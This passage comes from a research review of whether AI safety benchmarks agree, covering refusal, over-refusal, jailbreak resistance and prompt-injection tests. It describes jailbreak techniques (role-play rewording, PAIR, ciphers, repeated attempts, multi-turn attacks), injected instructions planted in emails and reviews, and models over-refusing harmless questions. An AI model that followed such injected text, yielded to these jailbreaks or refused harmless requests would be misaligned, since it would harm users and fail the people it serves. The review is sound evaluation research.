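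Some of the weak correlations may also come from noise. Desai and colleagues cut off responses to the refusal tests at 200 tokens, or about 150 words, so a scorer looking for detailed instructions would often have seen only the opening. They also used a temperature at which a model's answer to the same prompt can change between runs. When nearly all models pass a test, their ranking on it depends partly on chance. The three datasets on which Stewart and colleagues found scores near the maximum include the unsafe prompts from XSTest. Desai and colleagues kept those prompts because their own models' scores were more spread out.

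### Does the format matter more than the concept?

Desai and colleagues took every pair of their reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests and regressed the correlation between the two on whether they shared a concept and whether they shared a format. With three formats (multiple choice, free response with an exact-match scorer, and free response with a language model as judge), a shared format raised the expected correlation by 0.275 and a shared concept raised it by 0.138. With only two formats, judged by a language model or not, a shared format raised it by 0.526 and a shared concept did not raise it (the coefficient was −0.058).

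The design makes this apparently strong method effect hard to interpret for refusal. Nine of the ten refusal tests used a language model as judge and no other benchmark did, so the benchmarks judged by a language model are almost the same set as the refusal tests. Reasoning and comprehension tests count as different concepts with a shared format, and they tend to agree because able models do well on both. Their agreement makes format look more important overall, whether or not it affects refusal scores.

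The multiple-choice task from SG-Bench is the one refusal test that can separate the two explanations, and its results favour the one based on format. Its ranking of models was closer to the rankings from other multiple-choice tests than to those from free-response refusal tests. It correlated 0.51 with a test of synthetic reasoning problems and 0.50 with questions from the American law school admission test. Picking the safe option out of two is evidently a different skill from declining to write something harmful. That skill isn't just reasoning, because separate trait levels for the SG-Bench task and each of these reasoning tests predicted individual answers noticeably better than a shared level did.

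This task appears in 9 of the 45 pairs of refusal benchmarks, so it may explain some of the low correlations but probably not all.

### Same responses, different scorers

Khan and Hadfield-Menell provide better evidence about scorers, because their five scorers all judged the same stored responses. The scorers disagreed most on the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark. Its own scorer, which counts a response as unsafe if it gives some level of answer, flagged 97% of the responses in the benchmark's native setup. For the same prompts, StrongREJECT's scorer flagged about 45%, HarmEval's 35%, HEx-PHI's 29%, and JailbreakBench's, which requires specific harmful details, 12%.

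Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that a model's unsafe-response rate typically varied more when they changed the scorer but kept the prompts (median standard deviation 0.155) than when they changed the prompts but kept the scorer (0.099). The scorer mattered more for 8 of the 13 models, but they call the comparison only suggestive because their sample is small.

These figures describe how high the rates are, and a strict scorer can raise every model's rate without changing the models' order. The order did change, but mostly in the middle, where models moved a lot. One model fine-tuned for finance spanned nine rank positions depending on the prompts and scorer. Google's Gemma-2 was always among the three safest models, and two of the three "abliterated" models, which are copies edited to remove refusal, were always among the four least safe.

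How much the judge matters also depends on the responses. Zhang and colleagues had Claude and Gemini models re-grade 9,450 responses and found substantial agreement with GPT-5.2. Desai and colleagues re-scored four of their benchmarks with a different general-purpose judge, and none of their main statistics changed by more than 0.06. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), however, scores from two judges from different developers correlated at 0.990 on over-refusal but only 0.356 on harmful compliance, where they disagreed mostly on borderline responses. Judges apparently agree more easily on whether a model has refused a harmless question than on whether a hedged answer to a harmful one gives real help.

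### Agreement on fraud but not on privacy

Khan and Hadfield-Menell also applied Campbell and Fiske's comparison to ten categories of harm. A category passes if its rankings agree more across benchmarks than they do with other categories' rankings on the same benchmark.

| Category of harm | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 | Yes |
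| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 | Yes |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 | Yes |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 | Yes |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 | No |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 | No |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 | No |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 | No |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 | No |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 | No |

With 13 models, the margins in the first six rows are too small to mean anything. Fraud passes by 0.029 and malware fails by 0.027, but this doesn't show that fraud is a distinct trait and malware is not. Both columns are close to 0.8 in these rows, so a model's rank on fraud in one benchmark predicts its rank on fraud in another benchmark about as well as it predicts its rank on other harms in the same benchmark. We would expect this if refusal were a single trait that covers all topics. The table leaves out the cleanest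 test of that idea, which is the correlation between different categories on different benchmarks.

In the last three rows, the benchmark matters far more than the topic. A model's rank on privacy correlates 0.685 with its ranks on other topics in the same benchmark, but only 0.290 with its rank on privacy in other benchmarks. Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the prompts on which the scorers disagreed most and found that many were borderline. Some asked, for example, how surveillance cameras or data breaches could expose private information. One scorer would mark down any substantial explanation, while another would object only to step-by-step instructions. The benchmarks also share only category names, so "privacy" may mean different things in each.

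The high correlations also need some caution because the abliterated models may inflate them. Suppose two benchmarks rank the three safest and the three least safe of 13 models identically, but their rankings of the seven in between are unrelated. The rank correlation would still average 0.85. So values near 0.8 show that the benchmarks can distinguish a model with no refusal training left from a careful one, but not that they agree about the ordinary models a buyer might be choosing between.

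### Reconciling the results

Broadly, refusal tests agree when they use the same method, and less so as their methods diverge. Zhang and colleagues varied the topic and language of the prompts but kept the format and scorer the same, and found one strong factor. Khan and Hadfield-Menell changed the prompts and scorers but used only free-response tests, and found that agreement remained high for concrete harms but fell for contested ones. Desai and colleagues let everything vary and found patchy agreement.

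The largest of these datasets fits this pattern. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and had complete scores for 134 of them. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which use different prompts and judges, correlated at 0.89. This is the best evidence that two independently built refusal tests can measure the same thing across many models. Both benchmarks let the model answer freely and use a language model to grade the answer.

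Yet the five benchmarks of harmful requests in this study did not all group together. A single factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted the data badly, while three factors explained 77%. The usual version of parallel analysis, based on principal components, retained two factors, but the version matched to the team's own method retained three. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and a third refusal test, AHB, belong to the first. Do-Not-Answer groups with a test of truthful answers, and AdvBench groups with a test of health questions.

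The factors' names describe the content of the tests, but the factors also match the type of scorer. Language models graded every benchmark in the first factor. A classifier and a text-similarity measure graded the two in the second. The two in the third were the only ones that used string matching, which searches a response for set phrases. This shared scoring method is an obvious reason for AdvBench to agree with a health benchmark better than its subject matter would suggest. Eight benchmarks are too few to tell how much of the three-factor structure comes from the tests' content and how much from their scoring.

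Refusal tests also agree less closely when their prompts differ, even if their purpose is the same. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compares established refusal tests, whose prompts are fixed, with newly generated ones. Scores on two of the established tests, SimpleSafetyTests and the refusal task from WildGuard, had correlations between 0.61 and 0.68 with scores on the new prompts. The established and new prompts therefore measure something in common, but a model could still do quite a bit better on one set than on the other.

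Desai and colleagues argue that many safety concepts may have several sides, and that what counts as safe can depend on the task, the user, the setting and the standard applied. Two sound tests could then disagree because they cover different sides. In their view, weak correlations therefore don't prove that the refusal benchmarks are badly made. The HarmBench results give this argument some support, since direct requests and copyright requests seem to behave differently under the same scorer.

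This is a reasonable defence of the benchmarks, but it also counts against treating refusal as one trait, and it does not explain every disagreement. If refusal has a privacy side and a fraud side, two tests of the privacy side should still agree with each other. In the data from Khan and Hadfield-Menell, the fraud tests agree with each other but the privacy tests do not. Either some of the privacy tests are poor, or the idea of a privacy violation is too loose to give a stable ranking.

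### Refusing more or refusing better

When refusal tests agree, they may be measuring a general tendency to refuse rather than good judgement. In tests of over-refusal, models that refuse harmful requests more often usually refuse harmless ones more often too.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models with higher scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to have lower scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless questions that look harmful. The correlations were between −0.67 and −0.77. *SSP-Bench* reports a correlation of 0.836 between safety scores and over-refusal rates, which is positive because a higher over-refusal rate means a model refuses more harmless questions. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models, for example, had safety scores of 98% to 99% but answered only 78% to 84% of the harmless questions. Desai and colleagues used a more varied set of tests and found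 a weaker average correlation of −0.42 between performance on refusal tests and performance on over-refusal tests.

A simple model from signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar and psychologists later adapted to the study of perception, shows how this can happen. Suppose that a language model forms an impression of how harmful each request is, and refuses if the impression exceeds a threshold c. Impressions of harmless requests average 0 and impressions of harmful ones average d, both with a standard deviation of 1. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

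share of harmful requests refused = Φ(d − c)

share of harmless requests refused = Φ(−c)

Here d measures how well the model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and c how suspicious it has to be before it refuses. Take three models:

| Model | d | c | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | 93% | 31% |
| C | 3 | 1.5 | 93% | 7% |

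B and C have the same refusal score, but only C is better than A at recognising harm. B scores higher than A because it refuses more of everything. If the models on a leaderboard differ mainly in their threshold, c, their refusal and over-refusal rates will rise and fall together. The correlations from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues are strong enough to suggest that differences in threshold make up a large part of what refusal tests measure, and "refusal strictness" is a fair name for the factor.

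The item-level results from Desai and colleagues do not settle whether refusal and over-refusal are separate traits. When they paired a refusal benchmark with an over-refusal benchmark, using separate trait levels instead of a shared one improved prediction by 0.062, the largest gain for any pair of concepts and about three times the gain within refusal. But a single refusal threshold would also produce a large gain, because lowering it improves the refusal score and worsens the over-refusal score. In the shared version, they assume that a higher trait level makes success more likely on both benchmarks. They reversed the scores on privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks to avoid this problem, but they mention no such step for over-refusal.

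The trade-off may be weakening. Desai and colleagues found a correlation of −0.51 among models released before October 2024 and −0.30 among later ones. Newer models may differ more in how well they recognise harm, which could explain the change, but with about 26 models in each group it could also be chance.

Over-refusal tests also disagree with one another. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, several models refused far more often on XSTest, whose harmless questions contain alarming words, than on OR-Bench. In *SSP-Bench*, XSTest results had a weak negative correlation with results on newly generated over-refusal prompts. A model may have learned that "killing" a computer process is harmless and still refuse a sensible question about medication, so one over-refusal test is not a complete check on a refusal score.

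Some refusal tests reward excessive caution. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate how harmful the 315 English MultiJail prompts look, and it judged 45 of them to be harmless or open to a harmless reading. One of these asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details. A model gets the same credit for safety for refusing to answer this as for refusing to explain how to steal card details.

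## Does refusing a plain request predict resisting a jailbreak?

A model that refuses to write the fake bank message ought to have a head start when the user hides the same request in a role-play, since the right response is again to decline. The threshold model from signal detection theory shows when that head start carries over. With an average impression of harm d and a refusal threshold c, a language model refuses a share Φ(d − c) of plain harmful requests. If a disguise lowers the impression by an amount s, then

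share of disguised harmful requests refused = Φ(d − c − s)

If s is the same for every model, the two tests rank the models in the same order, because both depend only on the margin d − c. But s may well differ between models, for example because developers can train specifically against disguises. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025), such training raised one model's average safety score under seven jailbreak methods from 0.43 to 0.99.

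Two models with margins of 3 and 2.5 would refuse 99.9% and 99.4% of plain requests. A disguise with an s of 2.5 would cut those rates to 69% and 50%. If the disguise worked better on the first model, with an s of 3.5, that model would refuse only 31% of the disguised requests. It would then resist jailbreaks less well than the second model, despite refusing more plain requests.

### Nearly perfect refusal scores

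A difference between 99.9% and 99.4% is hard to measure, and this causes a ceiling effect. When nearly all models get close to the top score, the test loses most of its information about which is better. Here are six invented models:

| Model | Jailbreak attempts resisted | Difficult plain requests refused | Obvious plain requests answered, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 95% | 4 |
| B | 80% | 90% | 1 |
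| C | 70% | 80% | 5 |
| D | 60% | 85% | 3 |
| E | 50% | 70% | 2 |
| F | 40% | 60% | 10 |

The models rank almost the same on the difficult requests as on the jailbreaks. Only C and D swap places, so ρ is 0.94. With the obvious requests, ρ drops to 0.31. Models A to E each answered between one and five of these requests in a thousand, and chance can shift such a count by about two either way, so their order is mostly luck and only F clearly differs from the rest. A researcher who had used only the obvious requests might have concluded that refusal and jailbreak resistance are barely related.

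*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for three small open models, which were given 50 harmful requests, first in plain form and then with eight jailbreak methods. One of the three scorers, a language model, rated how specific and convincing each answer was. By that measure, neither Llama 2 nor Qwen3 gave harmful help with any of the plain requests, but their average attack success rates, computed here from the results for each method, were 10% and 23%. The third model, Vicuna, helped with 24% of the plain requests and 47% of the attacked ones. The plain requests therefore identified the weakest model but could not distinguish between the other two. The other two scorers gave very different attack success rates but ranked the three models in the same order under attack.

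### The same requests with and without an attack

To compare the two behaviours fairly, researchers need to attack the same requests that they also send in plain form. Early jailbreak studies were difficult to compare with one another, and *HarmBench* (2024) introduced a common set of requests and used it to run 18 attack methods on 33 models. MLCommons later built a benchmark around the paired comparison. Its main measure is

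resilience gap = safe-response rate on plain requests − safe-response rate under attack

*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results, for 39 open models and 1,200 requests. Under attack, safe responses fell from 79.89% to 60.07%, and all 39 models did worse.

A gap of this kind doesn't show whether the two tests agree, because the ranking would stay the same if every model lost 20 points. The grades give a rough idea of how far they agree. On a five-grade scale, four models kept their grade, 29 fell by one and six fell by two. This fairly even drop suggests that much of the plain ranking carried over. But five of the six models that fell by two grades went from Good to Poor. Someone who had seen only their plain scores would have considered them about as safe as a typical competitive chatbot.

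Results in the newer release vary more between models. Maple and colleagues found an average gap of about 21 percentage points for their three smaller models, but three of the five larger ones (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave *fewer* unsafe responses under attack than on plain requests. The team doesn't yet know whether these three detected the attacks, couldn't interpret them, or gave encoded answers that the scorer couldn't interpret. The gap for one of the smaller models may be overstated because the team used that model while developing its attacks.

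The rank correlation across models would be the most useful figure, but it cannot be computed from either release's tables because neither lists both rates for each model. Both releases do give the two rates for each topic of harm, and the correlations across topics below were calculated for this report. In the data from Goel and colleagues, the topics that models handled most safely on plain requests were mostly also the safest under attack, with a rank correlation of 0.87 across twelve topics. In the data from Maple and colleagues, the correlation was only 0.48 across eleven topics. In that data, violent crime had the lowest unsafe-response rate on plain requests, at 1.56%, but reached 16.67% under attack. Sexual content had the highest rate on plain requests, at 20.31%, and fell to 17.67% under attack.

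A correlation across topics does not imply a correlation across models. Still, the violent-crime result shows that a near-perfect refusal rate on plain requests does not guarantee resistance to jailbreaks. Maple and colleagues suggest that the topics with the most refusals have the most refusal behaviour for an attack to get around. Scoring errors may also have made the topics look more alike under attack than they were, since the scorer flagged many safe responses as unsafe.

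So, based on the paired data, a model that often helps with plain harmful requests will probably be easy to jailbreak too. Among models that nearly always refuse such requests, much of the difference in jailbreak resistance can't be predicted from the refusal score.

### Rewording a refused request

Simple rewording can get past some refusals. Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, studied two older OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. The user typed the attacks directly, so they count as jailbreak attempts here despite the paper's title. For each model, Heverin started with about 65 prompts it had refused, such as requests for ransomware notes and keylogging software. He then reworded each prompt 25 times, for instance by giving the model a role or making the request hypothetical.

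GPT-4.1 refused 94.7% of the reworded prompts and GPT-4o refused 95.6%. But at least one rewording succeeded for 31.8% of the original prompts with GPT-4.1 and 27.7% with GPT-4o. The content of a request mattered more than its wording. With GPT-4.1, reworded requests succeeded 24% of the time for ransomware text, 9.3% of the time for keylogger code, and never for other malware code.

Some of these successes may be less serious than they sound. One group of rewordings asked for a high-level or non-operational description, and another asked for something more conceptual, so the model may have answered a milder question. Heverin also counted partial help, such as a refusal followed by an informative summary, as a success. Partial help made up about a third of the successes against GPT-4.1 and less than a quarter of those against GPT-4o.

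### How many attempts does the attacker get?

The two ways of reporting Heverin's results, about 5% of rewordings or about 30% of prompts, differ because the second gives the attacker 25 chances. If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability p, then

chance of at least one success in K attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^K

Nguyen and colleagues point out that an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts, although the model is no weaker on any single attempt.

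GPT-4.1's failures were concentrated in a minority of prompts. If every prompt had the same 5.3% chance of failing per rewording, then by the formula about 74% would have failed at least once in 25 rewordings. Only 31.8% did, and the rest survived every rewording.

This concentration matters for comparing models. Suppose model A always helps with one request in ten and never with the others, while model B has a 2% chance of helping on each attempt at any request. With one attempt per request, A's attack success rate is 10% and B's is 2%. With 25 attempts, A's is still 10%, but B's is about 40%. Which model resists jailbreaks better therefore depends on how many attempts the attacker makes.

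Simply repeating a plain request can get a harmful answer. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 their 50 plain requests 100 times each, at an ordinary temperature setting. When the model answered each request once, the content scorer had found no harmful answers. Over 100 attempts, it found at least one for 50% of the requests, and an informal check by hand put the figure at about 42%. A cruder scorer that only checked for refusal phrases gave 100%, partly because it counted incoherent text as a success. Scoring 100 responses per request also makes it more likely that at least one is wrongly marked as harmful.

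Part of Heverin's result could therefore be due to chance variation in the responses rather than the new wording. To separate the two, he would have had to send each original prompt 25 times as well.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, worked out how attack success should grow with repeated attempts when requests differ in difficulty. If P is the chance that a model responds safely to a randomly chosen request, the expected share of requests still unbroken after k attempts is the average of P^k. Without an attack, some requests have P very close to 1, so the unbroken share shrinks slowly, roughly as a power of k. A strong attack gives even the safest requests some minimum chance of failure, so the unbroken share shrinks exponentially. In their experiments, a small Llama model under attack showed this faster decline, while a stronger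 GPT model stayed closer to the slow pattern. The gap between two models after one attempt may therefore be much wider or narrower after a hundred.

The budget can also change how attacks rank. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 32% for a fictional-scenario attack. When Nguyen and colleagues cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one and gave the fictional scenario five tries instead of one, the rewriting attack fell to 16% and the fictional scenario rose to 66%.

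Published scores account for repeated attempts differently. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) divides successes by all attempts, so a request that succeeds once in 100 attempts counts as a 1% success rate. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* instead estimates how much a reliable jailbreak would cost an attacker. Its estimates varied more than a hundredfold between four leading models.

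### Different attacks, different rankings

It only makes sense to ask whether refusal predicts jailbreak resistance if jailbreak resistance is itself reasonably unified. *aiXamine* (2026) gives safety scores for three kinds of attack: direct jailbreaks, ciphers, and PAIR, in which a second language model keeps revising the request after seeing the target's replies. These are five of the models:

| Model | PAIR | Direct jailbreaks | Ciphers |
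|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5 | 96.0 | 99.5 | 99.9 |
| GPT-5 | 75.0 | 98.8 | 96.8 |
| Claude-3.5 | 41.0 | 99.1 | 71.6 |
| Grok 4 | 23.0 | 96.8 | 99.7 |
| GPT-4o | 5.0 | 84.2 | 64.9 |

A model that does better than others against one attack usually does better against another. Across 13 models, the rank correlation computed here is 0.93 between resistance to PAIR and resistance to direct jailbreaks, and 0.71 between resistance to PAIR and resistance to ciphers. Four of the 13 are Qwen3.5 models, which score near the top on everything. Without them, the correlations are 0.92 and 0.63. A single model's scores can still differ widely between attacks. Grok 4 resisted nearly every cipher but failed against PAIR more than three-quarters of the time.

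Human attackers are harder to resist than automated ones. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), people attacked four models with special jailbreak defences, spreading each attack over several messages. They succeeded on 52% to 88% of 240 HarmBench requests, depending on the model, while a combination of automated attacks had succeeded on 0% to 68%. The models ranked similarly under both kinds of attack, with a rank correlation of 0.8 (computed for this report), but four models ranked at random would reach that one time in six. The defence that had resisted every automated attack, according to its developers' own paper, failed on 70% of the requests when humans attacked it.

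Cisco's *proprietary problems*, a comparison of 15 models by a company that sells security products, found that attack success rates for eight of the models differed by more than 15 points between single-message and multi-message attacks. Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose from 18% to 73% when the attacker could continue the conversation, while the rate for Amazon's Nova Lite fell by about 35 points. Turning on reasoning cut Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-message rate by 45 points.

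These comparisons suggest that models have a general tendency to resist jailbreaks, but that much of their resistance depends on the type of attack. Resistance to direct jailbreaks and resistance to PAIR seem more closely related to each other than either is to resistance to ciphers. That would make sense if a cipher attack's success depends partly on whether the model can decode the cipher. In the MLCommons data, encoding attacks and several other surface changes to a request produced unsafe responses 12% to 15% of the time, compared with 36% for role-play and 33% for requests wrapped in a form or other structure.

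### Identical training, different weaknesses

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same jailbreaks work on models that learned from the same text and had the same safety training. They used 25 "data recipes", each a particular collection of pretraining text with its own filtering. For each recipe they took three models that differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's initial weights and the order in which it sees the text. They then gave each of the 75 models the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models.

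Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. The team recorded how often each model failed to refuse each prompt and correlated these rates between pairs of models, correcting for noise with Spearman's formula. A high correlation means that the same prompts jailbreak both models.

| What the two models share | Correlation across prompts | Same best attack template | Prompts that reliably break one also reliably break the other |
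|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 67% | 75.0% |
| The same data recipe, different runs | 0.811 | 27% | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | – | 58.7% |

For all 25 recipes, changing the pretraining run made much more difference than also changing the data. When the team repeated one run from its original seed on other hardware, the new models correlated only 0.844 with the old ones and with each other, so tiny differences in computation are apparently enough to give a model its own set of weaknesses. These weaknesses are so distinctive that the team could use them to match all 75 models to their counterparts from the same run, and 50 random prompts were enough to do this 98% of the time.

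Much of the 0.811 correlation arises because some requests are easy for any model to refuse and some attack templates work on nearly all models. For a subset of 91 templates combined with 300 requests, the team subtracted the average strength of each template and the average difficulty of each request. The difference in correlation between models from the same run and models from different runs then grew from 0.210 to 0.525. The remaining variation comes from particular combinations, where a given template happens to work for a given request on a given model.

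The data recipe predicts little about which prompts make a model fail, but it matters a good deal for how often the model fails. It accounted for about 49% of the variation in overall failure rates, the pretraining run for 32% and the order of the safety training for 19%, though all three estimates are very uncertain. One model is not enough to judge a recipe reliably. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, they ranked them in the wrong order 23% of the time, judged by the average of all six models per recipe.

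A single jailbreak-resistance trait could explain a model's overall failure rate, but not why some templates work unusually well on it. The simple item response model assumes that each prompt has the same difficulty for every model and that models differ only in their trait level. Chang and colleagues' results contradict that assumption, because models have consistent weaknesses to particular templates, which they share with other models from the same pretraining run. When one template beat another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order reversed 25% of the time on a model from a different run of the same recipe, but only 2% of the time on a model from the same run. A test with only a few templates will therefore rank models partly by which of them happen to be weak against those templates.

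The largest of these models had one billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models, and all 150 came from one family. The same pattern appeared at 150 and 300 million parameters, but that doesn't show whether it holds at a thousand times the size. The scorer was also poor at recognising refusals. It put the average failure rate at 53%, but a check against human labels lowered the estimate to 28%. When two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand, models from the same run still agreed more than the others, by 0.156, with a wide margin of error (0.036 to 0.294).

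*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) provides some related evidence from larger models. It tested 20 open models of up to 70 billion parameters on 10,329 jailbreak prompts, and measured how similar each pair of models' internal representations of harmless prompts were. The more similar the two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No very similar pair had weak transfer, and the relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters. But these models came from only three families, so similar models often shared a developer and its training methods.

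Chang and colleagues' models could also help researchers estimate the correlation missing from the MLCommons tables. The team collected responses to 1,240 plain harmful requests as well as to the jailbreaks, and has released its labels for individual prompts. Researchers could use these labels to check whether, among models with the same safety training, those that refuse plain requests most often are also the hardest to jailbreak.

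## Do tests of injection resistance agree with one another?

Injection tests could disagree for more reasons than tests of refusal or jailbreak resistance. Their designers have to choose what the agent is working on, where the attacker's text appears, what the attacker wants and how much of the attacker's plan the agent must carry out for the attack to count as successful. Any of these choices could change how models rank.

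### Three agent benchmarks

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) pairs each of 17 user requests, such as one for reviews of a dentist, with each of 62 attacker instructions, such as one to unlock the user's front door, to give 1,054 test cases. Each test starts just after the agent has fetched some data for its user. The planted text takes up the whole of a field that an outsider could edit, such as the body of a review. An attack meant to cause direct harm succeeds if the agent's next action is to use the harmful tool, while an attack meant to obtain data succeeds only if the agent both retrieves the data and sends it on. The attack success rate does not depend on whether the user gets an answer.

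*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates office work, workplace chat, travel booking and banking. The agent receives a request, such as paying a bill, and has to choose which tools to use. As it works, it encounters planted text in emails, files or web pages. A program then checks the state of the environment to see whether the attack succeeded, for example whether money has gone to the attacker's account. The team avoided using a language model as judge because a successful injection might hijack the judge too. A separate check covers the user's task, and *SecOPD* (2026) points out that one run can count as a success for both the user and the attacker.

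The check on whether the agent completed the user's task isn't always fair. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a case in which the planted text replaces the contents of the bill the user wants paid, so the agent cannot finish the task whatever it does. AgentDojo has also grown, from 629 attack cases in the first version to 949 in the version used in *SecOPD*. The share of cases in the office environment rose from 38% to 59%, so overall averages from the two versions are not directly comparable.

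Indirect Prompt Injection Arena (IPI Arena) is newer and covers 41 scenarios: 18 with ordinary tools, 15 in which the agent writes code and 8 in which it operates a screen. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), each scenario starts partway through a conversation, and the attacker controls one passage of the data. In one scenario, the user asks about urgent emails, and a fake marketing email tells the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, the attack succeeds only if the agent both takes the harmful action and gives the user no sign of it in its reply. A program checks the action, and a language model judges the reply. There is no separate score for the user's task.

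Under this rule, an agent that obeys the attacker but tells the user about it counts as safe, which can greatly affect comparisons between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 2.6 times the attack success rate of Claude Opus 4.5 (1.3% against 0.5%), but the breakdown by judge implies that it took the harmful action only about 1.5 times as often. Much of the difference in success rates came from what the models told the user afterwards.

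### Harmful and harmless goals

An injection has to get past several obstacles, which a simple model can separate:

attack success rate = f × (1 − r) × c

Here f is the chance that the agent treats the planted text as an instruction to follow, r is the chance that it then declines because the goal looks harmful, and c is the chance that it manages to carry out the task. Only f measures whether the agent takes instructions from the right source. A harmless goal gives it no reason to decline, so r is zero. Suppose two agents can carry out every task, so that c is 1:

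| Agent | f | r for harmful goals | Harmful goals achieved | Harmless goals achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 90% | 5% | 50% |
| B | 20% | 50% | 10% | 20% |

A looks safer than B in a test with harmful goals because it is better at refusing, even though B is less easily fooled by injections and looks safer when the goals are harmless. Scores on a benchmark full of harmful goals would therefore correlate with scores on refusal tests even if how easily a model is fooled had nothing to do with refusal.

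Cui and colleagues measured the size of this effect with 86 harmless planted tasks, such as checking grammar, and 99 that break the model developers' usage policies. On Llama 3, the harmless tasks succeeded 48.44% of the time and the harmful ones 13.29%. If refusal is the only difference, then r, the share of otherwise successful harmful tasks that refusal stops, is about 73%. Nearly a third of the harmful tasks never succeeded on Llama 3 in any application or with any attack wording, but 8% of the harmful tasks succeeded more than half the time. The main experiments covered only three models and no tool use, so they cannot show how often the choice between harmless and harmful tasks would change a ranking.

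Most of the attackers' goals in InjecAgent, such as unlocking the user's door or paying $3,000 towards a mortgage, would be unobjectionable if they came from the user. But such a request looks odd in a product review, and most of the agents have standing instructions not to use tools in ways that could harm the user. Zhan and colleagues noticed that attacks failed in two ways. Sometimes the agent took the planted text for ordinary content and passed it on to the user, which has little to do with refusal. At other times the agent recognised a risk and its response was close to refusal, as when Claude 2 declined to grant someone permanent access to a smart lock.

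The other benchmarks differ in how much a habit of refusing would help a model. In AgentDojo, attacks rarely succeeded when the goal was obviously sensitive, such as emailing an authentication code. IPI Arena uses harmful actions close to what the agent was already doing, such as marking an email as read, which do not look harmful. Its scores should therefore be less closely tied to refusal than AgentDojo's.

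### Safety through incompetence

The last term, c, gives weak agents better scores. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the models that did best on ordinary tasks tended to be easier to attack. They suggest that weaker models often failed to complete the attacker's task even when the injection had worked. One attack told the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal details to the attacker. It never succeeded against GPT-4o, which often managed only one of the two steps.

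InjecAgent scores its data-theft cases in two separate steps, retrieving the private data and sending it on, so its results show where an attack failed. Two small open models, Mistral-7B and StripedHyena-7B, each retrieved the data in about 25% of the cases where their output was usable. Mistral then sent it on 88% of the time, and StripedHyena 15% of the time. The overall attack success rates for data theft were 20.1% for Mistral and 3.2% for StripedHyena, which makes StripedHyena look six times safer even though it retrieved the data about as often. StripedHyena may have resisted the instruction to send the data, but only 36% of its outputs were usable at all, so it was more likely unable to complete the task.

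An agent can appear to resist injection because it isn't capable enough to finish the attacker's task. The paper introducing WASP, a benchmark for web agents, called this "security by incompetence". According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026), attacks in WASP partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases. A defence can also make an agent appear resistant by preventing it from completing tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026) cites results for a defence called CaMeL on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with 560 attack cases. No attack succeeded against any model, but no model completed any user tasks either.

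Researchers can correct for this by also giving the agent the same tasks as direct requests from the user, as in the ideal study described earlier. If r and c don't depend on how the instruction arrives, dividing the attack success rate by the success rate for direct requests gives f. An agent that completes 40% of the tasks for its user and 10% for an attacker would have an f of 25%. Scoring partial success, as InjecAgent's two steps allow, also helps.

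### Counting broken outputs

Some agents reply with text that a scorer cannot interpret as either an action or an answer. Zhan and colleagues report attack success both as a share of usable outputs and as a share of all outputs, and the choice matters a great deal for weak models:

| Agent | Usable outputs | Attack success, usable outputs | Attack success, all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | 1.7% | 50.0% | 0.9% |
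| Qwen-7B | 24.1% | 87.4% | 21.1% |
| Claude 2 | 59.8% | 11.4% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4 | 98.8% | 23.6% | 23.3% |

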